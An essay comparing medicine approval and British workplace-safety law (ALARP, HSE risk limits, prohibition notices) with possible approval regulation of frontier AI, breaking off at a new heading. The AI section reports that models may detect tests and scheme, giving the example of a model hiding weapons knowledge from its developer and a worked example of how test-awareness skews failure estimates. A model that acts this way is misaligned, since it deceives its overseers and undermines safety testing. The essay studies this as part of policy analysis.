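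Deaths in later trials, which studied other groups of patients, led to the suspension in September 2024. EMA's *Oxbryta* reports that eight children at higher risk of stroke died on Oxbryta and two on placebo. It also describes a trial on leg ulcers in which one patient died on Oxbryta in the first 12 weeks and none on placebo. Everyone in that trial then received Oxbryta, and another eight died in the next 12 weeks.

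The number of deaths is small. Even if the drug had no effect on survival, ten deaths would split eight to two, or more unevenly, about one time in nine. The eight later deaths in the leg ulcer trial had no placebo group for comparison. This evidence of harm was enough to take the medicine off the market, although a company could not get a medicine authorised with equally weak evidence of benefit. The lower standard for withdrawal seems right when the possible harm is death and the proven benefit is a better blood test result.

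The correction was quick once it began. EMA opened its review on 29 July 2024 and recommended suspension on 26 September. The Thalassaemia International Federation recorded that in June researchers were still presenting encouraging results from 199 patients on long-term treatment, but with no placebo group for comparison. Citeline's *EMA Discusses Fatal Events That Prompted Pfizer To Pull Oxbryta* reports that Pfizer did not contest the findings and withdrew the drug from 35 countries.

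EMA's committee acted in September partly because two registry studies seemed to show more attacks of pain after treatment began. The final analysis of those studies did not confirm this, although the placebo-controlled trials did show more attacks. The committee never found out why patients were dying, and it could not identify a safeguard or a group of patients for whom the drug was worth the risk. The Commission made the continued suspension binding in December 2025.

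### How the need for approval changes testing

Counting right and wrong decisions leaves out much of what an approval system does. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the system's main costs come from the experiments companies run before the decision. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. It also follows the regulator's methods closely. New drugs tend to earn more than old ones, so a company that expects to submit another drug has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

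On this view, a regulator that refuses few applications may still have a large effect, because most drugs fail during trials, and companies could have sold many of them if trials were not required. Peltzman's objection applies here too, because the expense of testing stops companies from developing some good drugs. These losses do not appear in the approval figures either, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Still, drugs fail so often that requiring companies to test them before selling them is probably worth a good deal of delay.

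The effect weakens after the first sale, as the late Makena trial shows.

### Pressure from companies and politicians

A regulator may also decide wrongly under outside pressure. Drug companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News. Critics of the agency's closeness to industry often cite Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the drug's main trial was not good evidence that it worked, and none voted that it was. The agency approved Aduhelm the following June because it removed amyloid from the brain. Three advisers resigned, and congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen.

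Individual officials can also come under political pressure. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible for Elevidys, left in July 2025 amid a dispute over the drug and attacks from allies of President Trump, but returned within two weeks.

Other critics accuse the FDA of arbitrary refusals. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, makes this accusation in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), which opposes government vetting of AI. His examples include Replimune's melanoma treatment and uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which the company reported slowed the disease by 75%. He also notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, although companies were testing far more drugs than before the pandemic.

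The approval count is weak evidence, since most drugs now in early trials will not reach the FDA for years, if at all. Both treatments could also be doubted on ordinary scientific grounds. Replimune's main trial had no comparison group, and uniQure's 75% figure came from comparing 12 patients with records of untreated people rather than with a placebo group.

Marchand's stronger complaint, taken from a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, is that the FDA reversed its earlier advice to the companies. A company may spend years on a trial that officials said would be acceptable, and it cannot add a placebo group afterward if their successors disagree. If companies stop trusting the FDA's advice, the agency also loses some of its influence over how they test.

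A second regulator gives some protection against pressure on the first. The EMA's committee gave negative opinions on both Aduhelm and Elevidys after the FDA approved them. Neither American politicians nor the FDA's advisers had any say in the committee's vote.

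## What does the workplace duty to reduce risk require, and can it require stopping?

Under British workplace law, an employer that has taken every reasonably practicable precaution can normally carry on, even if the work is still dangerous. The state can stop such work, but mostly through powers separate from the duty to reduce risk. Inspectors can serve notices, ministers can ban a process, and some industries need permission before they start.

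### What the Act requires

Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 covers other people whom the business may affect, such as customers, contractors and the neighbours of a chemical plant. The employer must "conduct his undertaking in such a way" that it does not endanger these people's health or safety, again as far as is reasonably practicable.

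An employer that breaks either section commits a crime, even if no one is hurt. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, enforces the Act in factories, on building sites and in other higher-risk workplaces. Its prosecutions led to over 300 convictions in 2024/25. Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences of up to two years, according to HSE's account of how it regulates.

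Prosecutors must prove that the employer exposed people to a real risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that they need not identify what the employer should have done. Under section 40, the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975, an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution instead. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975).

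Some employers do meet the burden. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article from the trade union research institute ETUI-REHS, describes how two road workers were electrocuted after their employer, HTM, told them to move a lighting tower. The tower, which could extend to 9.1 metres, touched a power cable 7.5 metres above the ground. HTM was acquitted because it had done what was reasonably practicable. The article argued that this defence broke European law, but in 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the European Commission's case against Britain on the point.

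Unlike a drug company, an ordinary employer has to prove its case only if someone prosecutes, often after a death.

### Edwards and gross disproportion

The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". HSE takes its definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it would cost too much to prop every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal found against the Board, which had not weighed the danger of this roadway against the cost of making it secure.

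Lord Justice Asquith's test, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, weighs the amount of risk against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Bampton's (2025) slides for the British Occupational Hygiene Society add, from the same judgment, that the owner must make this calculation before the accident. An employer that never considered a precaution is therefore badly placed to argue later that the sacrifice would have been too great.

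The test favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would. An employer must adopt a safeguard even when its cost exceeds its benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

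Most employers never do the calculation, because HSE normally judges them by "good practice", the standards it accepts as satisfying the law for a given kind of work. In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE tells inspectors that they should not normally accept less protection than current good practice gives. An employer that prefers another method must show that the alternative is at least as safe. If good practice doesn't fully cover a hazard that could harm many people at once, the employer may have to do more. HSE then gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is unlikely.

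New technology may have no good practice to follow, so employers and inspectors have to compare risk and sacrifice directly. HSE staff helped to test this approach on a machine-learning model that checks X-ray images of welds, in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025).

The courts might not always insist on gross disproportion. In *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, Elliott and Appleby question HSE's reliance on *Edwards*, a personal injury claim decided 25 years before the Act, for duties that are now criminal. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about factory noise under older legislation, Lord Mance also objected that requiring gross disproportion added to the words of the statute. HSE has kept the test, and an employer that ignored it would take a considerable legal risk.

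### The arithmetic

For larger decisions, HSE may expect a cost-benefit analysis. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance that a pipeline operators' association has put online, reduces the test to a formula. A measure is not worth doing for the risk it removes if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The benefit is the number of deaths and injuries the measure would prevent, multiplied by a sum of money for each. RoSPA's *Resources for costing accidents* gives HSE's older figure for a workplace death, £1,576,000 in 2011 prices. About 70% of it represents the human loss, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost income. Inflation since then would bring the total to roughly £2.3 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the employer's average cost for a fatal accident at £111,200 in 2025 prices, about a twentieth of that £2.3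 million. An employer that counted only its own losses would therefore buy far too few safeguards.

The disproportion factor has no official formula. HSE notes in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. Its nuclear inspectors started from the factors HSE had submitted to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. An employer has to spend more to prevent each expected death when the danger is greater.

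In an invented example, ten people work at a metal press, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed by it in any year. The press therefore causes an average of 0.005 deaths a year, or one every 200 years. A guard would cost £400,000 and last 20 years, which is £20,000 a year. It would remove four fifths of the risk and so prevent 0.004 deaths a year, an annual benefit worth £9,200.

The guard costs about 2.2 times as much as the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. With a factor of 3 the employer must install it, and would be excused only if it cost more than £27,600 a year. (This leaves out injuries, which would strengthen the case for the guard. It also leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to the future. At HSE's rates of 3.5% for costs and effectively 1.5% for safety benefits, the ratio rises to about 2.5.)

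The employer could then remove the remaining risk by having a robot do the ten workers' tasks. Each year, the robot would cost £60,000 and prevent 0.001 deaths, a benefit worth £2,300. The cost is grossly disproportionate because it is 26 times the benefit. The employer can therefore keep using the press without buying the robot, even though each worker still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at it each year.

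The answer depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check directly, because doing so would mean watching one press for 200 years. The guard costs 1.1 times its benefit if the true risk is twice the estimate, but 4.3 times if the risk is half the estimate, in which case the employer need not install it. HSE therefore wants employers to test how far their conclusions depend on their assumptions, especially if they are arguing against a safeguard. It also does not let them use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine good practice. If such guards are already a recognised standard on other firms' presses, a calculation is unlikely to justify leaving one off.

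According to the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an employer must subtract whatever it gains from a measure, such as lower replacement costs, from the measure's cost before comparing that cost with the benefit. If the robot also saved £55,000 a year in wages and repairs, its net cost would be £5,000, or 2.2 times the benefit, and the employer would have to buy it.

### HSE's three regions

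The disproportion test determines whether an employer needs one more safeguard, but it sets no limit on the danger that remains. HSE supplied a limit in a scheme it first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. It wrote the 1988 document on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the scheme to hazards in general in 2001.

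The scheme divides risks into three regions. The top region contains risks that HSE calls intolerable or unacceptable. HSE would rule out an activity in this region whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. The middle region contains risks that people will tolerate for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the employer has assessed them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, which most people would regard as trivial. The legal duty still applies to these, but HSE does not usually pursue further reductions.

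HSE's numerical guidelines for the boundaries are:

| Risk in any one year | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
| The risk of death to a member of the public, imposed in the wider interest of society, is above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable |
| The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |
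| A worker's or member of the public's risk of death is below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The press in the example was in the middle region both with and without the guard. The guard cut each worker's risk from half the upper limit to a tenth of it.

Few British industries come near the limits on individual risk. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. HSE accepts that these limits "rarely bite" and that public concern often matters more. In the late 1990s the public's risk of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, because people objected to landlords endangering tenants to save a small sum.

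The criterion for 50 deaths comes from the oil and chemical sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion is much stricter than the limit for individual workers, so HSE treats 50 deaths at once as much worse than 50 separate ones. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of one death per century, while a factory with 100 workers, each facing a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, would average ten and still be within the limit for individuals. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may be wrong for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

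HSE has been less consistent about enforcing safeguards against such disasters. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes its solicitor's view that any judgement of gross disproportion should reflect the danger of many people dying at once. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely "societal" risks, where the concern is the total number of possible deaths and not the danger to any one person. For those risks, HSE asks companies to adopt cheaper measures voluntarily, which is a weak response to the kind of accident for which it wrote its strictest limit.

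HSE doesn't list the exceptional reasons that could justify an intolerable risk. Its clearest example is an emergency crew that briefly enters great danger to save lives. It also says that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war. A government that badly wanted a dangerous industry could therefore probably find a reason to keep it.

HSE describes these limits as guidelines to apply with common sense. They are not law, and an employer doesn't commit an offence merely by exceeding one, but they shape how HSE regulates and what it recommends to ministers. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP advice to inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the three regions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats fixed limits and ALARP as different kinds of criteria for accepting risk, and HSE's scheme combines them.

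### Can stopping count as a precaution?

An employer that has taken every other reasonably practicable precaution could still eliminate the risk by giving up the activity. It is unclear whether the Act can require this. No appeal court appears to have decided whether an employer in that position can break section 2 or 3 simply by continuing lawful work.

The wording of section 3 suggests that the duty cannot require stopping, because a duty to conduct an undertaking in a certain way implies that the undertaking will go ahead. HSE's introductory guide also treats stopping as outside the duty. It says that some risk will remain after an employer has reduced it to the ALARP level, and that this risk cannot be eliminated "unless the activity is stopped". If section 3 did require closure, a jury might have to decide whether a circus or a motor race was worth having, with the organiser bearing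 the burden of proof.

There are also good arguments that the duty can require stopping. Section 2 requires an employer to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable, without referring to the way it conducts its undertaking. Several regulations made under the Act put avoidance first. An employer must prevent exposure to a hazardous substance, for example by not using it, and may rely on ventilation or masks only if prevention is not reasonably practicable. The rules on work at height forbid sending someone up a ladder if they could reasonably do the job safely from the ground.

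Judges have considered closure too, though not under the 1974 Act. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), heavy rain flooded a factory and left the floor slippery with oil. The firm spread all the sawdust it had and let the night shift work, and a man slipped and was injured. The House of Lords rejected his negligence claim, but it asked whether a prudent employer would have closed the factory rather than let people run the risk.

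Whether the duty can require stopping depends largely on how broadly the activity is defined. A chemical company ordered to drop one dangerous process can still conduct its undertaking in a different way, but the same order would put a company with only that process out of business. On the most plausible reading, the duty can require an employer to give up a task, material or method when there is a safer way to achieve much the same result, but not to close a lawful business simply because the remaining risk is high.

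HSE's treatment of engineered stone fits this reading. The stone is popular for kitchen worktops, and cutting it releases silica dust that can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. In guidance for worktop makers, HSE points out that low-silica stone of equivalent quality is available, "removing any justification for riskier practices". It also warns that cutting stone dry can expose workers to five to ten times as much dust as cutting it wet. HSE plans more than 1,000 inspections over 12 months. Australia went further and banned engineered stone in July 2024.

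Even if closure did count as a precaution, it would seldom be required once its costs were weighed against its benefits. Suppose the metal press earns £1 million a year. UKOPA's (2006) slides on HSE's guidance treat business losses from a plant shutdown as a cost of a measure, so the employer could count this income as a cost of closure. Once the guard is in place, closing the press would prevent 0.001 deaths a year, and the lost income would be about 435 times the benefit. Under the highest of HSE's rules of thumb, which requires a measure unless it costs more than 10 times its benefit, the employer would have to close the press only if it killed someone more than once every 23 years on average. Each of the ten workers would then face a risk of death of about 1 in 230 a year, more than four times the level that HSE calls intolerable.

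The more profitable an activity is, the more deaths this calculation would allow before requiring the employer to stop. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that a pure comparison of costs and benefits puts no upper bound on risk. The upper limit in its scheme provides one. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the same principle, that some risks may be too serious to permit whatever the economic consequences.

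The duty may also leave people free to accept a risk themselves. In 2005 the Hampstead Heath Winter Swimming Club went to the High Court because the Corporation of London, fearing prosecution under section 3, would not let club members swim in a pond without a lifeguard. The judge held that the Corporation had misread the Act, because adults who knew the danger and chose to swim would be creating the risk themselves. That reasoning does not apply to a business whose activity endangers people who have not agreed to it.

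### Notices, bans and permission in advance

An inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice under section 22 of the Act. The notice can take effect at once and lasts until the employer has dealt with the danger, and ignoring it is a crime. It can also cover work that has not yet begun. The inspector can serve a notice without an accident or a breach of the law, and does not have to show that a further safeguard would be cheap enough to be required.

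The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal but normally has to obey the notice in the meantime. In 2013 inspectors served one on Chevron because they thought corrosion had made the stairs to the helicopter deck of a North Sea installation unsafe. Chevron had the metal tested and found it strong enough. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the tribunal could consider the new tests, even though the inspectors could not have known the results when they acted. British law therefore lets an inspector stop work on a reasonable suspicion, which the employer can disprove afterwards.

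Ministers can use regulations to ban a substance or process. HSE's 2001 document describes two situations in which it would consider recommending a ban. In one, the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody can find reasonable measures they "could feel confident would work in practice". In the other, experts may think the controls adequate, but society doubts that people will always follow them or does not want the risk at all.

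Such bans are rare. Regulations made in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain because it readily turns to vapour. Older rules banned pottery glazes that gave off too much lead, after manufacturers had developed safer ones. Employers had alternatives in both cases, which made a ban much easier to justify. HSE is concerned with whether a safeguard will work in practice, and European regulators suspended hydroxyethyl starch for a similar reason, after hospitals kept giving it to the wrong patients.

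In some of the most dangerous industries, Britain requires operators to show how they control the risk before they may operate. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case, which identifies what could cause a major accident and shows how the operator controls the risk. An operator may not run an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. HSE oversees more than 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks with accepted safety cases (HSE, 2025).

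The offshore system moves the operator's burden of proof to before work starts, as medicines law does for drug companies. But the regulator still mainly checks whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator does not have to show that the country needs its oil, or that the oil is worth more than the harm a disaster would cause. On land, chemical sites with major accident hazards mostly don't need a regulator's acceptance before they operate, but the authorities must prohibit a site from operating if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

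No one may build or operate a nuclear power station without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which can also use the licence conditions to order an operator to shut down a reactor. For a new type of reactor, a minister must first decide, under regulations of 2004, whether its benefits to individuals or society outweigh the harm its radiation may do to health. Chris Huhne, then energy secretary, decided in favour of two designs, the AP1000 and the EPR, in 2010. If a minister decides against a design, no one may use it in Britain, however many safeguards its maker has added.

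## Which features of medicine approval carry over to a frontier model?

The requirement that a company satisfy a regulator before selling a product could apply to frontier models with little change. The way regulators judge a medicine is harder to carry over, because they can take certain facts about drugs for granted. For example, every packet contains the same substance, and a drug mostly endangers the person who takes it.

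Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for medicines. A regulator needs a product it can define, firms it can identify and risks it can measure. It must also be able to see what firms are testing and developing, and to enforce a ban on unapproved products. In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought better tests and experience with lighter rules might change that.

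### Defining the product

A medicines regulator approves a particular molecule, made and taken in a particular way. Because thousands of patients take the same medicine, the regulator can pool their results.

A frontier model is less fixed than a medicine. Its developer keeps adjusting it, and customers may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to software that lets it search the web or run programs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these changes may alter the risk, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

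A regulator also has to say which models need approval. Frontier AI still has no agreed definition, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), and a definition based on capability changes as models improve. The usual answer is a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, suggests covering any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or any within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. The relative threshold keeps up with the industry, but a model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer be covered once somebody trained another with more than 10^27, even though the first model would be no safer than before.

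According to the Cato Institute, an advantage of an FDA-style process is that it has to base its decisions on specific risks, not on computing power or general concern about what a product can do. A threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, as long as it does not also decide the result of the examination.

Medicines law has procedures for products that change. A company that alters how it makes a drug must tell the regulator, and for a major change it needs approval first. Since 2022 American law has also let makers of medical devices agree changes with the FDA in advance, which suits software that its maker regularly retrains. An AI regulator could use similar procedures for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but it could do little about a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

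Speed is also a problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that models often come and go within 10 to 15 months. The EU's timetable for a medicine is about nine months, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. An AI regulator would have to work much faster, or assess closely related models together.

### Benefits without an indication

A regulator judges a medicine for one indication at a time, and the indication largely determines what the trial should measure. For example, a trial of a pill to prevent strokes measures how many participants have strokes. A frontier model can write software, translate a contract and explain a blood test, so there is no single result to measure.

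A regulator cannot say that benefits outweigh harms without evidence of the benefits. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, says that policymakers have examined AI's harms but mostly taken its benefits on trust. The institute wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and show that it helps society, not just that it makes money.

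*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also starts from the generality of models but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because a model has countless safe uses, from reading medical scans to finding weaknesses in software, holding one back could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease. Delay does cause harm, but a list of uses doesn't show how much. People can already do many of these things with models on the market, so a new model's benefit is only its improvement over those. A new drug likewise offers less to patients who already have a good one.

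A regulator could measure that improvement for a few important uses, for instance by having some hospitals use the new model and others the old one, and comparing their mistakes. But it would still have to decide how many correctly read scans make up for one successful cyberattack. The FDA and EMA also have to weigh different kinds of effects against each other, though usually the same patients stand to gain and lose.

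### Harm to people who never used the model

A patient can decline a drug after hearing about its risks, but many people affected by AI have no such choice. The AI Now Institute distinguishes a system's users, the organisations that buy it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. For example, an employer may buy software to screen job applicants, who often have less power than the employer and no say in the purchase.

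A frontier model puts an even wider group at risk. If criminals use one to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients may be harmed without ever having used the model. Harm can also cross borders. An EU refusal protects European patients from a drug even if Americans go on taking it, but refusing a model in Europe would not protect European hospitals from attackers who use it elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines.

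Medicine relies heavily on warnings and informed consent, but these are of little use for a frontier model because a user's consent to the risk doesn't protect other people. The regulator has to consider harm to others from the start, whereas medicines regulators do so mainly for special cases such as opioids and antibiotics.

Other systems of prior permission already consider harm to people who don't use the product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems before release, describes the American rules for new chemicals. A manufacturer that wants to try a new chemical on a limited market must first show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk to health or the environment. So harm to outsiders changes what an AI regulator should assess, but it does not weaken the case for requiring approval. If anything, it strengthens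 that case, because outsiders cannot protect themselves by refusing the product and the developer may never have to pay for their losses.

### Measuring the risk

Drug regulators know where to expect most harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so companies test for liver damage, and doctors know what it tends to lead to. Common harms appear often enough in trials for statisticians to estimate how likely they are.

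Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything comparable for catastrophic AI risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval. Regulators may be able to list some possible disasters but not estimate their probabilities, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Developers use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Financial regulators made this mistake before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

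*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature in April 2026, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. Most organisations did not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems.

Unlike drug companies, AI developers can repeat a test thousands of times without hurting anyone, but even thousands of clean results can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 30,000 tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

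A computer might run 300 million tests if it could also mark the answers. But whether a bad answer leads to a catastrophe also depends on the attacker's skill, the victims' defences and luck, and a laboratory cannot repeat all of that so many times.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike a drug, a model might recognise that it is being tested. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell mentioned the concern that training could encourage models to behave well only when tested. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recounts that by 2025 researchers had seen frontier models attempt some forms of scheming in controlled settings, though not competently. A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It might, for example, hide what it knows about biological weapons so that its developer does not add safeguards.

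Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100 ordinary uses, but detects that it is being tested in nine tests out of ten and always behaves safely in those. Testers will then see one failure in every 1,000 tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Researchers are trying to get around this by making tests more realistic and by studying the computations inside a model as well as its answers. Ordinary tests can also reveal serious problems, as when OpenAI's tests found high levels of deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. A bad result is much more informative than a good one, because a model that deceives its testers when it could have behaved well is unlikely to be safer in use. Current tests can therefore give a regulator good reason to refuse a model, but much weaker grounds for calling one safe.

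That does not mean a regulator should refuse every model for which someone can describe a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest response just because the world ended in an exercise, and say regulators should also consider how people would respond. A developer could never rule out every imaginable disaster, so the regulator would need to explain how the model could plausibly cause the harm and what evidence would count against that explanation.

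### Seeing what firms test and develop

Drug companies find it hard to hide a new medicine. They patent the molecule, register it with the FDA before testing it in people, and depend on doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it. The regulator sees trial results at roughly the same time as the company.

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the ones that do are also well known. Carpenter and Ezell think this might keep the number of firms manageable, though cheaper methods could let many more in. They are more concerned about businesses that build products on another company's model. Such a business may choose the safeguards and monitor how customers use the product, but it often lacks the developer's expertise and knowledge of the model.

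They also doubt that regulators would learn about all the relevant tests. Developers are reluctant to share information, and some do not record their internal testing in detail. Close supervision can also require many staff. In banking, American government agencies had more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. The FDA also has trouble getting companies to finish studies once a drug is on sale. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had promised 85 further studies but had completed only 26 five years later.

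More recent work suggests that the worst gap concerns models a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release. A drug company, by contrast, must send the FDA its trial plans and results before and during testing. California and New York now require some reports on internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no provision in either state's law for checking them independently.

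Outsiders can at least test a model before its general release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as evidence that they can keep probing a model and report the problems they find. But the project involved only a small number of organisations concerned with security, and no experts in medicine or human development. Such a group is well placed to find software weaknesses but much less likely to notice how a model affects vulnerable teenagers.

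### Enforcing a ban

A ban on unapproved models works only if the regulator can detect violations. Large training runs need data centres full of specialised chips, so the companies that supply the computing power may notice an unreported run. *Certified Safe* treats better tracking of computation as one of three urgent tasks, along with improving tests and deciding what would make a model ready for release.

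Developers could also move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell take this seriously, but medicine gives some grounds for hope. Europe's requirements were once looser than those of the United States, and over time they rose towards the American standard rather than lowering it. That took decades, however, and developers are unlikely to hold back frontier models for that long.

Medicines regulators hardly have to worry about theft, because a drug that fails to win approval usually goes unused and endangers nobody. But a thief who copies a withheld model's weights can run it without the monitoring that its developer would have applied.

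The developer's own staff may also go on using a withheld model. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. They can let an internal model change the company's code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. Anthropic's chief executive had recently said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code.

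*AI Behind Closed Doors* uses a calculation to show how internal use could speed up the next model. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. If an internal model helped researchers cut it to a ninth in a year, they would make two normal years' progress in one, since a ninth is a third of a third. The figures are hypothetical, but a developer that withheld such a model from the public could still gain a large private advantage from it, and the dangers of its next model might arrive sooner.

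Approval that applies only to sales does not cover theft or internal use before a model is sold. The American rules on dangerous pathogens, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes, are a better precedent. A laboratory must register with the government before it may possess or use certain agents, such as the Ebola virus, even if it never intends to sell anything. To register, it must submit a security plan that covers its buildings, stocks and computer systems. A similar rule for frontier models could require protection against theft and limit internal use from the day a model exists.

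Published model weights are harder to recall than a medicine. In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered almost all of the poisonous elixir that patients had not already drunk. No inspector could collect every copy of a file that thousands of people had downloaded. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, proposes requiring hosting sites to remove harmful models, but this would only stop new downloads from those sites.

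A developer that offers a model through its own servers can cut off every customer at once, which is faster than any drug company can recall a medicine. It would make sense to demand much stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model on its own servers, where it can correct a mistake.

### Permission to train

Refusing a marketing authorisation does not stop research. After the EU refused Elevidys, Roche could still seek permission for more trials of it. Likewise, if a regulator refused to let a developer release a model, the developer could still train a larger one, unless the law gave the regulator a separate power over training.

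The closest counterpart in medicine is permission for trials in people. In the United States, a company sends the FDA its plans and results from laboratory and animal studies, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency delays the trial with a clinical hold. A hold can also suspend a trial already under way. The FDA can impose one if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk.

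During a hold the company cannot enrol anyone new, and it normally has to take existing participants off the drug. In July 2025 the FDA halted several of Sarepta's trials of gene therapies for another group of muscle diseases, after a participant died of liver failure. These therapies used the same type of virus as Elevidys. The agency had to decide only whether it was safe to continue testing them, not whether they would eventually deserve approval.

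The rule about missing information would suit AI training well because a regulator could stop a run without proving the model would be dangerous. The 30-day rule is more doubtful because it has the same weakness as the 1938 drug law. A training run would go ahead if the regulator failed to act in time.

A clinical hold also exists mainly to protect volunteers, and training a model involves none. The danger comes from what the model may be able to do, who might steal it and how the company will use it. The regulator would have to judge this before the model existed, with less evidence than animal studies provide before a drug trial. It could learn more during training. *Certified Safe* proposes estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. If those abilities far exceeded the forecast, the regulator would have a reason to halt the run, just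 as early side effects can halt a trial.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing control over training gradually. At first, developers would only have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, like the safety case for a nuclear power station. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as already happens with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

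### Approving the model or its uses

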